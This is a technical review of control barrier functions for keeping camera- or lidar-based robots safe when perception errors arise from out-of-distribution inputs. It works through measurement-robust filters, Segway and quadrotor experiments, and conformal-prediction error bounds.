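# Control barrier functions for safe perception-based control when sensor inputs are out of distribution

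## Barrier functions and the problem of a state estimated from images

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical tool for keeping a machine safe while another controller operates it. The designer writes the safety requirement as a function h of the machine's state that is non-negative exactly where the machine is safe. For instance, h can be the distance to an obstacle minus the minimum allowed distance. A small optimisation runs many times a second and changes the controller's command only when that command would let h fall too fast. Engineers have built such safety filters for cars with adaptive cruise control, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots.

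The method requires the machine's state, which includes its position, its speed and its distance from the obstacle. A robot that relies on a camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) has to estimate this state from images or scans, usually with a neural network. Such networks can make large errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to train and calibrate them. If the estimated state is wrong, the filter computes a wrong limit, and the proof of safety no longer applies to the machine.

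### The barrier condition

The theory deals with control-affine systems, which have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input. The function f gives the system's motion when the input is zero, and g gives the effect of the input. "Affine" means that, at any given state, doubling u doubles its effect. Both functions must be locally Lipschitz, which rules out infinitely steep changes and gives the system a single trajectory from each starting point.

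The safe set C consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. It is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C. In this theory, safety means only forward invariance, so a robot that never moves can be safe.

According to the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), Nagumo proved in the 1940s that C is forward invariant for a system without inputs if and only if h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, where h = 0, provided the slope of h is nonzero there. This condition is awkward for a controller because it doesn't constrain the system until it reaches the boundary. Several later methods instead required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which would prevent a car from ever getting closer to an obstacle, however distant.

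CBFs sit between the two. The function h is a CBF if, at every state in the region of interest, some available input u satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −κ(h(x)).

The left side is ḣ, the rate at which h changes, split into two parts. L_f h is the slope of h multiplied by f and gives the change that happens without any input. L_g h is the slope multiplied by g and gives the part that the input can influence. On the right, the designer chooses κ, a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0.

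This condition keeps h non-negative by limiting how fast h can decrease, and the limit tightens as h shrinks. Far inside the safe set, h and κ(h) are large, so the system may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary κ(h) is zero, so h may not decrease at all, which is Nagumo's condition. If κ multiplies h by a constant k, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt), with equality in the worst case. This lower bound decays towards zero but never crosses it.

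Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proved the field's foundational theorem in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. If h is a CBF, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks an input satisfying the inequality makes C forward invariant. They also proved a near-converse for systems without inputs. If a closed and bounded set is forward invariant, its h satisfies a condition of this kind for some κ, so requiring the inequality is hardly stricter than requiring safety. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the right side of the inequality is positive and h must rise. A disturbance that pushes the system out is therefore followed by a return. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage against noise and modelling errors. The advantage holds only if the controller computes h from the true state.

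### The smallest change to the command

The inequality usually leaves many inputs open, and something has to choose among them. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, proposed to let an optimisation choose. Their barrier took a different form, a function B that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set, with the rule Ḃ ≤ γ/B for a positive constant γ. The 2016 paper added the form with h, which stays finite at the boundary and is therefore easier to handle on an embedded computer. In today's usual version the filter solves

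minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −κ(h(x)),

where u_nom is the input proposed by the nominal controller, the one that pursues the task and may be unsafe. If u_nom already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it through untouched. Otherwise the filter returns the nearest input that does satisfy it. Because the dynamics are control-affine, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program (QP), among the easiest kinds of optimisation. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, put the achievable rate at about 1,000 solutions per second. One loose end is that the theorem asks for a Lipschitz continuous controller, and the output of an optimisation need not be one. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, supplied conditions under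 which it is.

The 2014 cruise controller had a hard requirement to keep a following distance in metres of at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, so 50 m at 100 km/h. The desired cruising speed was a soft requirement, which the program could relax for a penalty whenever the two conflicted.

A good h is still hard to find. A car that needs 40 m to stop cannot brake in time to avoid an obstacle 20 m ahead, so the safe set must also exclude states from which braking can no longer prevent a collision. Castañeda and colleagues note that designing a valid CBF is still a research problem even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. They also note that, even with a valid CBF, solving the QP requires perfect knowledge of the state, which cameras do not provide.

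### A car and a wall

A one-dimensional example is enough to show the filter at work and the way it fails. A car is at distance d from a wall and drives towards it at speed v, which the controller sets directly:

ḋ = −v.

The car must keep at least 1 m away, so h = d − 1 m. Let κ multiply h by 1 per second. There is no motion without input, so L_f h = 0, and L_g h = −1. The barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −(d − 1), or

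v ≤ d − 1,

with d in metres and v in metres per second. Suppose the nominal controller always asks for 5 m/s. At 10 m from the wall the limit is 9 m/s and the filter does nothing. At 6 m it begins to intervene. At 3 m it allows 2 m/s, and from there the remaining margin halves every 0.7 seconds. After 3 seconds the car is 1.1 m from the wall and creeping. It never gets to 1 m.

Suppose the distance now comes from a camera and the estimate is 2 m too long. At a true distance of 3 m, the estimate is 5 m and the filter allows 4 m/s, twice the safe speed. If the error stays constant, the filter actually enforces v ≤ d + 1, where d is the true distance. The car passes the 1 m mark after 0.7 seconds, still moving at 2 m/s, and hits the wall after 1.4 seconds at 1 m/s.

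At impact, the filter's estimate of the distance is 2 m, which gives a safe value of 1 m for h. The QP had a solution at every step, and every solution satisfied the constraint. The promised return to the safe set does not occur either, because at a true distance of 0.5 m the correct condition would require the car to reverse, while the condition computed from the estimate permits it to move forwards at 1.5 m/s.

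The effect of an estimation error depends on its size, its direction and the car's distance from the wall. A constant overestimate of half a metre would bring the car to rest half a metre from the wall, which violates the safety constraint without causing a collision. A constant overestimate of more than 1 m would cause a crash. A constant underestimate of 2 m would be safe but would stop the car permanently 3 m from the wall. At 50 m from the wall, an error of 2 m in either direction has no effect, because the filter would not intervene anyway.

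That last case illustrates a point made by Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. They call test conditions OOD when they differ from those in the training data, and they argue that roboticists should ask how competent the whole robot remains under such conditions, whereas machine-learning research tends to study the learned model in isolation. For the car, the error at 3 m matters far more than the average error over a test set.

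### From the state to the image and back

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, gave this problem the mathematical form that much later work has adopted. The robot does not observe x. It observes a measurement

y = p(x),

where the sensor map p stands for everything between the world and the pixels: the scene, the light, the lens. Dean and colleagues assume that p is deterministic and that an ideal inverse q exists, with q(p(x)) = x for every state. In other words, each image belongs to one state only. Nobody can write down q for a camera, so engineers train an approximation to it from pairs of images and recorded states. This learned function q̂ is the perception map, and its output is the state estimate

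x̂ = q̂(y) = x + e(x).

The perception error e(x), the difference between the estimate and the true value, depends on the state, and this dependence can change the outcome. Suppose a network judges distance by how tall the wall appears in the image, and the car approaches a wall only three fifths as high as those in the training images. At 3 m the network again reports 5 m, but the error shrinks as the car approaches because the estimate is always five thirds of the true distance. The car stops 0.6 m from the wall, which violates the safety requirement but avoids a collision. The error at 3 m is the same as in the previous case, so measuring it only there would not distinguish the two.

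The safety theorem still holds under perception error if the error e(x) never exceeds a known margin ε. The filter can then require an input that is safe for every state within ε of the estimate, which is the idea of the measurement-robust CBF. Such a bound is hard to establish because it must hold at every point, and Dean and colleagues remark that the analysis of learning methods usually concentrates on mean error. In their simplified model, the bound loosens as the number of training examples near the current state falls, and there is no finite bound when no examples are nearby.

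### An unfamiliar state and a changed sensor

Two rather different events go by the name of an OOD input, and the notation makes it possible to keep them apart.

An image can be out of distribution because the state is unfamiliar, even when the sensor map is unchanged. Suppose all the training images of the wall come from drives that stopped 4 m away from it, and the car is now 2 m away. The camera, the light and the wall are as before. The ideal inverse q still gives the correct state for this image, but the learned map q̂ has had no examples in this region, so its output there is extrapolation. A robot's own actions can take it into such states. Castañeda and colleagues describe how a learned controller behaves unexpectedly once the system's path leaves the region that the training data cover. In principle this is straightforward to fix, either by collecting data at 2 m or by having the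 controller avoid such states.

The other event is a change in the sensor map itself, caused by fog, rain on the lens, or an obstacle whose shape appeared in no training image. The car may be at an ordinary distance of 8 m, but the image is now p′(x) for some new map p′. Even a flawless perception map would then fail, because q inverts p and will in general return the wrong state for an image produced by p′. Retraining can sometimes help. For example, a camera knocked a few degrees to one side still produces a different image for each distance, so a new network could learn the new relation. In dense fog, however, the images at 5 m and 8 m may be identical, in which case no method can recover the state from the image and the assumption that q exists fails. The low wall is an intermediate case. The same image could show a low wall at 3 m or a high wall at 5 m, and telling them apart requires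 further information, such as a second view or a known height.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) models the second event by making perception a function of both the state and the environment. In its experiment, a car in the driving simulator CARLA had to keep its lane and its distance from a vehicle ahead. Three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the controllers used the true state from the simulator. When they used estimates from two widely used vision networks, YOLO for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings, only the nine scenarios with clear skies ended safely. The other 45, all with fog or rain, ended in a collision or a departure from the lane.

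The controllers and roads were the same throughout, so perception caused the failures. Miao and colleagues chose the five bad weather conditions because they were extreme, so the 45 failures out of 54 cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail on ordinary roads. They also describe the images on which they fine-tuned the networks only as a customised CARLA dataset, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the fog was. The controllers were conventional steering and speed controllers with an emergency braking rule and no CBF filter, but a filter fed with the same estimates would have had the same problem.

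In one of their foggy scenes, the network did not detect the vehicle ahead, a failure that is hard to describe as an error of some number of metres. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) explicitly distinguishes failed detections from the state disturbances that measurement-robust barrier functions handle. In the car example, if the network misses a wall, it produces no value of d for that wall, so the filter cannot compute h and a larger ε does not help.

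### Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random noise in the sensor or the system. If the car stands still and the estimated distance flickers by 5 cm from one frame to the next, the flicker is aleatoric. More training data will not remove it, but the engineer can measure it and allow for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network trained without foggy images has epistemic uncertainty about them, even if its output is steady from frame to frame.

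A steady estimate can still be wrong. The 2 m overestimate that made the car hit the wall was constant, so an engineer who judged the estimate by its scatter would have rated it excellent.

An unfamiliar state is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty. A changed sensor map also causes epistemic uncertainty at first, because the network has no examples of the new conditions, but the uncertainty may not stay epistemic. After engineers train the network on thousands of foggy images, the remaining uncertainty about the distance comes from information that the fog has removed, which more images cannot restore. It therefore behaves like aleatoric uncertainty, as defined above.

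Yun and Azizan (2025) observe in *ATOM-CBF* that most research on safe perception-based control has dealt with aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that a fixed error bound suits this kind of uncertainty because the size of sensor noise on familiar inputs can be established in advance. On an out-of-distribution measurement, however, the true error can far exceed the assumed bound. They add that earlier tests of formal error bounds used classical regression models or artificial constant offsets, and did not include the deep networks most prone to such failures.

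### A guarantee that lapses silently

The CBF theorem requires either the true state or a valid bound on the error of the estimate. A robot that relies on a camera does not have the true state, so it depends on an error bound, which engineers establish on data that resemble the training set. An OOD input can invalidate this bound while the controller keeps running normally. The perception map returns an estimate for any image, even a grey rectangle, and the filter finds a control input that satisfies its inequality for that estimate and sends it to the wheels. No step compares the estimate with the true state, which is unavailable during operation. Any warning has to come from an additional component, such as a score of how unfamiliar the image is to the network, and the CBF theorem does not guarantee that the score is right.

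Replacing the single estimate with a set of possible states leaves the problem of ensuring that the set contains the true state. Miao and colleagues tried this approach on their 45 failed scenarios. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, to return a set of states that could have produced the current observation. The car then acted on the riskiest state in the set. They prove that this is safe as long as the set always contains the true state. On scenarios outside the network's training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the driving tests, the method made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8%. The other 12 still ended in a crash or a lane departure, and Miao and colleagues found from the logs that the true state had been outside the set in those scenarios.

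## A Segway balanced from camera images: safety under a known error bound

Dean and colleagues tested the measurement-robust CBF (MR-CBF) on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep correcting its tilt. Their filter uses the state estimate x̂ and an error margin ε(y), which may vary with the camera image y. The proof of safety is short and relies entirely on the perception error never exceeding ε(y).

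### One input for every possible state

Let X(y) be the set of all states within ε(y) of x̂. The true state could be any of them, so a single input u has to satisfy the barrier condition for them all:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −κ(h(x)) for every x in X(y).

Such an input must exist for every measurement that the robot can obtain inside the safe set. Dean and colleagues point out that this worst-case condition is difficult to verify for a given h, and that it may not fit into a convex optimisation, the kind a robot can solve many times a second. They replace it with a stricter condition that uses only the estimate and subtracts a buffer:

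L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − (a(y) + b(y)‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h(x̂)),

where a(y) = ε(y)·(Λ_f + Λ_κ) and b(y) = ε(y)·Λ_g.

The constants Λ_f, Λ_g and Λ_κ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and κ(h). For example, if the state changes by one unit, L_f h changes by at most Λ_f. The function h is an MR-CBF if, at every measurement from the safe set, some input strictly satisfies the inequality. When ε = 0, the inequality is the ordinary barrier condition.

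The term b(y)‖u‖ grows with the input because an error in the estimated state can cause an error in the estimated effect of the input on h, and a larger input magnifies that error. Where b(y) is at least as large as ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, a larger input increases the required margin at least as much as it increases the estimated rate of change of h. The condition then has a solution only if the system's motion without any input is safe enough to cover the margin a(y).

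The proof takes a few lines. Define

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + κ(h(x)),

so that the barrier condition at the true state is c(x, u) ≥ 0. The true state is at most ε away from the estimate. Between the two, the first term of c changes by at most εΛ_f, the second by at most εΛ_g‖u‖ and the third by at most εΛ_κ. Together these changes are no larger than a + b‖u‖. The filter chooses u so that c(x̂, u) ≥ a + b‖u‖, and therefore c(x, u) ≥ 0. The true state satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at every moment, and the CBF theorem keeps it in the safe set.

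If the real error E is larger than ε, the margin is too small, and the same calculation shows that the barrier condition at the true state can fail by up to (E − ε)(Λ_f + Λ_κ + Λ_g‖u‖). This violation is small when E is only slightly larger than ε, but no guarantee remains when E is many times larger.

### Cones and slack

The filter still chooses the input closest to that of the nominal controller, but its constraint is no longer linear because it contains the length ‖u‖. A linear expression in u must now be at least as large as a multiple of ‖u‖. The points that satisfy such an inequality form a cone, so the problem is called a second-order cone program. It is somewhat harder to solve than a quadratic program, but it is still convex, and standard solvers handle it in real time.

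For some measurements the constraint may have no solution, but a controller that runs many times a second must still return an input. Dean and colleagues therefore add a slack variable δ so that the optimisation always has a solution. The optimisation can then violate the constraint by δ, at a large penalty pδ², and the true state is only guaranteed to satisfy ḣ ≥ −κ(h) − δ. If κ multiplies h by a constant k, h can fall to −δ/k. For the car in the previous section, with k = 1 per second, a sustained slack of 0.3 m/s would let it move 30 cm past the 1 m mark.

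The theorem also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous. Dean and colleagues prove this for the version with slack, which may violate the safety constraint, as long as ε is never zero. They leave it open for the version without slack, which strictly enforces the constraint.

### The car with a margin

For the car and the wall, most of the machinery drops out. L_f h is zero and L_g h is −1 everywhere, so Λ_f and Λ_g are both zero. Only κ(h) = d − 1 varies, by 1 m/s for every metre. The buffer is ε, and the filter enforces

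v ≤ d̂ − 1 − ε.

If the camera overestimates the distance by a constant e, so that d̂ = d + e, the speed limit reaches zero at a true distance of 1 + ε − e metres, where the car stops. The car is safe exactly when ε ≥ e.

With the earlier overestimate of 2 m, a margin of 0.5 m puts the stopping point half a metre behind the surface of the wall, so the car hits the wall at 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. A margin of 2.5 m stops it safely, 1.5 m from the wall. But the same margin stops the car 3.5 m from the wall when the camera is perfect, and 5.5 m away when it underestimates by 2 m. If the car's task is to park 2 m from the wall, it fails in both cases.

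A test on a real robot supports the formula. In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) used the same kind of margin on a four-legged robot fitted with a radar. They predicted a stopping distance of 0.758 m, which is the required clearance plus the margin divided by k, and the robot stopped at 0.777 ± 0.015 m. They built the margin from error bounds on the range, the closing speed, the bearing and the robot's own speed. The radar's resolution largely determines these bounds, and engineers can check them before deployment. A neural network that estimates distances from images has no comparable specification. Even for radar, the guarantee assumes that the sensor never misses the obstacle.

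### How much error the filter can tolerate

A margin that covers the error is useless if it leaves the filter without a solution. Dean and colleagues prove that h is a valid MR-CBF if, at every state x in the safe set, the error margin stays below

ε̄(x) = ½·max{ ‖L_g h(x)‖/Λ_g , (L_f h(x) + κ(h(x)))/(Λ_f + Λ_κ) }.

The first ratio is large where the input has a strong and predictable effect on h, and the second is large where the system would be safe without any input. Only one of them needs to be large enough. The factor ½ is needed because the filter evaluates its condition at the estimated state, while the formula uses the true state, and the two may differ by the same ε again.

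For the car, Λ_g is zero, so the first ratio has no upper limit and a solution exists for every margin, though it may require the car to reverse. Wherever the car is, braking leaves it farther from the wall than driving on would. Most systems have a nonzero Λ_g.

*A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives a minimal example. A single number x must stay between −1 and 1 while it follows ẋ = x + u. Without input, x moves away from zero, so u has to push it back. The example uses h = 1 − x² and κ(h) = h. Suppose the estimate of x is 0 and the error can be as large as 0.8. The barrier condition requires u ≤ −0.575 if x is really 0.8, and u ≥ 0.575 if x is really −0.8. No input satisfies both, so no filter can satisfy the worst-case condition.

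In this example, the Lipschitz buffer also makes the MR-CBF condition stricter than necessary. A short calculation shows that the exact worst-case condition has a solution at every estimate as long as the error stays below about 0.57. The MR-CBF condition has no solution at some estimates once ε reaches 0.155, because it assumes that each function is as steep everywhere as it is at its steepest point. Between these two values, a safe input exists at those estimates, but the MR-CBF filter cannot find it. Nanayakkara and colleagues criticize Lipschitz bounds in general for this conservatism.

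### How many images that takes

Dean and colleagues turn the tolerable error into a specification for the perception map: its error must stay below ε̄(x) wherever the robot may go. They then ask how much training data would achieve that, using a simple model of the error,

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N(x).

N(x) is the number of training examples whose states lie within a distance γ of x. The first part is the error from treating these neighbours as if they were x itself, and L measures how quickly such neighbours become misleading. The second part comes from noise in the recorded states and shrinks as the map averages over more of them. Write T(x) for the larger of the two ratios above, which makes T(x) twice the tolerable error. The specification holds if, everywhere in the safe set,

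N(x) > 4σ²/(T(x) − 2Lγ)².

With σ = 0.1, L = 1 and γ = 0.05, the condition requires more than 4 nearby examples where T is 0.2 and more than 100 where T is 0.12. A state with no nearby examples never meets it. Where T is 0.1 or below, no number of examples is enough because the first part of the error alone is at least T, so the engineers have to count examples within a smaller radius. Data should therefore be densest where the filter tolerates the least error, but people rarely collect training sets this way.

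The model has limited theoretical support. Dean and colleagues derive it for a map that averages the recorded states of similar training images, which is much simpler than a neural network. Even for this map, the bound holds only with high probability and for one fixed image at a time. The safety theorem requires the bound to hold over a whole region of states, an extension they call nontrivial.

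For OOD inputs, the more serious weakness is that N counts the training examples recorded near the current state, regardless of what the current image looks like. Suppose engineers have recorded 100 images of the usual wall from within 5 cm of the 3 m mark. With the numbers above, in metres, the error there is at most 6 cm. Now the car meets the low wall of the previous section, and the network estimates 5 m at a true distance of 3 m. The error is 2 m, but N is still 100 and the bound is still 6 cm. Fog, a new obstacle shape or low evening sun can also increase the error without changing N.

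The averaging map counts similar images, and a foggy image might have no similar ones in the training set. Dean and colleagues convert this count into a count of states by assuming that nearby states produce similar images. That assumption is true for one fixed sensor map, so the conversion discards the evidence that the sensor map has changed. However, a count of images would not have detected the low wall, because its image looks like one of the usual wall at 5 m, and the training set may contain many of those.

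### The Segway, simulated and real

The simulated Segway moved in a straight line. Its safe set limited the pitch angle and pitch rate together, so the closer the vehicle was to its maximum tilt, the more slowly it could tilt further. In a preliminary test, Dean and colleagues subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. The standard CBF filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside from the same starting point.

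In the main test, a fixed virtual camera took 15 images of the Segway per second. The perception map was a kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to its training examples. Dean and colleagues trained it on 800 images from a regular grid of positions and pitch angles, using noisy readings from the Segway's motion sensor as labels. They again set ε to 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with the standard filter, although the estimation error never exceeded 0.183. With the robust filter it stayed safe, and the largest error was 0.201.

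In the safe run, the error slightly exceeded the margin, so the theorem did not apply at that moment. By the calculation above, an excess of 0.001 can do very little harm, but it shows that in practice such a margin is a round number someone picks after looking at the errors. The Lipschitz constants were estimates too. Dean and colleagues took the steepest slope between neighbouring points of a grid, which can miss a steeper slope in between. The comparison consists of only one run per filter. The camera, the lighting and the range of poses matched the training images, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs.

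A real Segway also has limited torque. To brake, it must first roll forwards under its own body so that the body leans back, and if it is too close to the obstacle it has no room to do this. The requirement "stay behind the 2 m line" is therefore not a valid CBF. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a backup set, a small region in which a simple known controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely. For the Segway, it is a region around standing upright and still. The safe set then includes every state from which the backup controller would reach that region within a fixed time, here one second, without crossing the line. The filter needs no formula for this larger set because it simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current estimate and imposes the robust barrier condition at several points along it.

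Cosner and colleagues ran this filter 250 times a second on a modified Segway, in the first hardware test of MR-CBFs. A commercial stereo camera supplied the position. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed and tilt accurately enough to need no margin. By comparing the position estimates with motion-capture data, they found an upper bound of 0.4 m on the error. They drove the Segway towards the line at 1 m/s. Without measurement robustness, it crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position was still on the safe side. With the robust filter, it stopped before either its estimated or actual position crossed the line.

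This is good evidence that the method works when the error bound is correct, as it was here because a laboratory instrument had measured the errors in the test setting. Cosner and colleagues assumed that the optimisation has a solution at every state, and left the question of when this holds to future work. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) partly answers that question for a related construction. It proves that if the estimated state lies in a suitably reduced set, then the true state is in the safe set and at least one safe controller exists, despite input limits. It also assumes a bound on the estimation error.

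### When the possible states require opposite inputs

The problem in the example with ẋ = x + u also arises when a robot is heading toward a pillar and its position estimate is too imprecise to show whether the pillar is slightly to the left or right of its path. The robot must steer right in the first case and left in the second. Several works from 2026 try to get around this problem.

Nanayakkara and colleagues keep the system away from ambiguous states. Besides h, their filter enforces a second barrier that confines the system to states where L_g h has the same sign, so that an input in one direction is right for every possible state. If the second barrier has the same ambiguity, they add another, which is why the barriers are called recursive. They tested the idea on a simulated system with two state variables, each with an error of up to 0.5. This system has no valid MR-CBF. A filter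 that solves the exact worst-case condition worked at first but let several trajectories drift into a region where no safe input remained. The recursive barriers kept the trajectories out of that region. The method gives up part of the safe set and assumes a single input of unlimited strength, which a real motor cannot provide.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, accept some risk instead. Their drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) splits the barrier condition in two. For the part without the input, it takes the worst value over all possible states. For the effect of the input, it trusts the estimate:

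min over x in X(y) of [L_f h(x) + κ(h(x))] + L_g h(x̂)·u ≥ 0.

This kind of filter picks the side of the pillar that is right for x̂. It can fail only if L_g h at the true state differs from L_g h at the estimate in an unfavourable direction. After solving for u, the filter can compute the worst-case effect of that difference. If the left side of the inequality exceeds this effect, the input is provably safe. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, but there is no proof, and the method offers no alternative. Rober and colleagues don't report how often the check succeeded. For the car and the wall, L_g h is constant, so the check always succeeds and the filter again reduces to v ≤ d̂ − 1 − ε.

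Rober and colleagues' neural variant (NMR-CBF) computes the tightening with a small network that takes the estimate and the error bound as inputs. They first train the network to imitate the DMR-CBF, then refine it on simulated runs, penalizing true safety violations, departures from the nominal controller and large margins. The resulting filter has no formal guarantee, and they state that the network may tighten too little away from its training distribution. The filter therefore has its own OOD problem, separate from the camera's.

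They compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs, with constant random errors up to a known limit. With a limit of 0.3, the results were:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Timeouts | Time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF-QP (tightening adjusted online) | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
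| Duality CBF (exact worst case) | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

Flight time is only about a tenth of a second shorter than with the exact worst-case filter. The gain in computation is much larger, and the exact filter's 45 ms per step would be too slow for many quadrotors. In a simpler planar test, the exact filter caused more visible hesitation in front of the obstacle, and the gap in time to goal was wider. Neither comparison includes the original MR-CBF, so they do not show how much the new variants improve on it.

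The comparisons include R-CBF, which Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada proposed earlier in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025). Its tightening depends on two hand-tuned constants and does not account for the size of the error. In that paper's Segway simulation, where the estimates always looked safer than the true state, R-CBF was meant to provide the robustness that a standard CBF lacks. On the quadrotor, it failed in 15.5% of runs with one setting of the constants and in 3.8% with another, so hand tuning did not replace an error bound in these tests.

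Rober and colleagues also tested the neural filter on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own odometry, which had underestimated the distance walked by up to 18% in test runs. They added an artificial sideways error of 15 cm. The standard filter kept the robot safe in seven of ten trials, and the neural filter did so in all ten. They had set the error bound to cover both the artificial error and the growing drift, which they knew beforehand.

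### Perception contracts

All of these filters take the set of possible states as given. The work of Miao and colleagues on correcting learned perception seems at first to avoid this, since a network produces their set instead of an engineer choosing a round number. Their method relies on a perception contract, which assigns to each true state the set of outputs that the perception system may produce there. The contract must meet two conditions in a stated range of environments: conformance, which means that the real outputs always fall within the assigned sets, and correctness, which means that the controller keeps the system safe whichever permitted output it receives.

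The true state is unknown during operation, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract to get the set of possible states described in the previous section. The ball of radius ε around x̂ is a special case of such a set. In general, the set can be lopsided, for instance if fog makes the network overestimate distances but never underestimate them, and its size can vary with the network's output. This improves on a single ε, which must be large enough for the worst image and is therefore too large for the others.

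It still assumes a known bound, though. It assumes that the true state is always in the set, rather than that the error never exceeds ε, and this failed in almost 9% of new cases. The Bayesian network had learned its sets from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. Miao and colleagues concede that any other method of building the sets from data would face the same difficulty.

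The method also does not detect unfamiliar images, because the Bayesian network receives only the three numbers that the perception system extracts from each image: the heading error, the distance from the lane centre and the distance to the vehicle ahead. If a clear image and a foggy one yield the same three numbers, they lead to the same set of possible states. That set accounts for the fog only to the extent that similar fog in the training data widened it, for clear and foggy images alike.

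## A race car with noisy lidar: error bounds that hold with a stated probability

In the Segway experiments, engineers measured some errors and then picked a margin that seemed large enough. Conformal prediction instead uses errors measured on held-out data to calculate a margin that covers the next error with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. It needs no model of the sensor noise and works for any perception map, including a deep network whose errors nobody can analyse. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) combines it with a measurement-robust CBF and tests the result on a simulated race car. The probability applies to one control step at a time, and only while the errors in operation resemble those in the held-out data.

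### The 95th smallest of 99 errors

Split conformal prediction gets its name from splitting the labelled data in two. One part trains the perception map. The other part, the calibration data, measures its errors. Suppose engineers have trained a network to estimate the distance to a wall and have kept back 99 images whose true distances they know. They run the network on these images, record the size of each error and sort the list. For a miss rate α of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. With k errors, the general rule is to take the rth smallest, where

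r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule follows from a counting argument. A new image brings the number of errors to 100. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. Yang and colleagues state the rule for errors drawn independently from one distribution, which are always exchangeable. The rule also works for scores other than distances, so it can set the threshold at which a robot rejects a world model's prediction.

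The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 errors to return a finite margin, so a smaller miss rate α requires more data. With α = 5% and fewer than 19 errors, r is larger than k and the margin is infinite.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and over the cases the car meets. Coverage typically deviates from 95% by about two percentage points between calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 99 errors gives a margin with lower coverage. Coverage can also vary between types of wall. For example, if low walls make up 3% of both the calibration images and the walls the car meets, and the network is wrong by 2 m at each one, the rule can still return a margin of 0.3 m. That margin covers 95% of all cases but fails at every low wall.

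### Calibration on a grid of states

An average over states is of little use to a robot that may spend most of its time in the worst ones, so Yang and colleagues calibrate each region of the state space separately. They model the measurement as y = p(x, δ), where δ is random noise whose distribution is unknown and may depend on the state x, but does not change over time.

They first lay a grid over the workspace so that every state lies within a distance ρ of some grid point. At each grid point x_j they collect repeated measurements, for example from a simulator, run the perception map on them and apply the conformal rule to the errors. This gives a local bound E_j. The margin for the whole workspace is

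ε = max_j E_j + (L_p L_q̂ + 1)ρ,

where L_p and L_q̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor map and the perception map. The second term covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance ρ away from a grid point changes the measurement by at most L_p ρ and therefore the estimate by at most L_p L_q̂ ρ, while the true state itself has changed by ρ. At any fixed state in the workspace, the perception error then stays within ε with a probability of at least 1 − α.

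This second term can be large. If the product of the two constants is 50, a grid with ρ = 1 cm adds 51 cm to the margin. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be conservative and suggest a finer grid, but with three state variables, halving ρ multiplies the number of grid points by eight. For some scenes, no finite L_p exists. For example, a lidar ray that grazes the inside corner of a corridor suddenly becomes metres longer when the car moves forward slightly.

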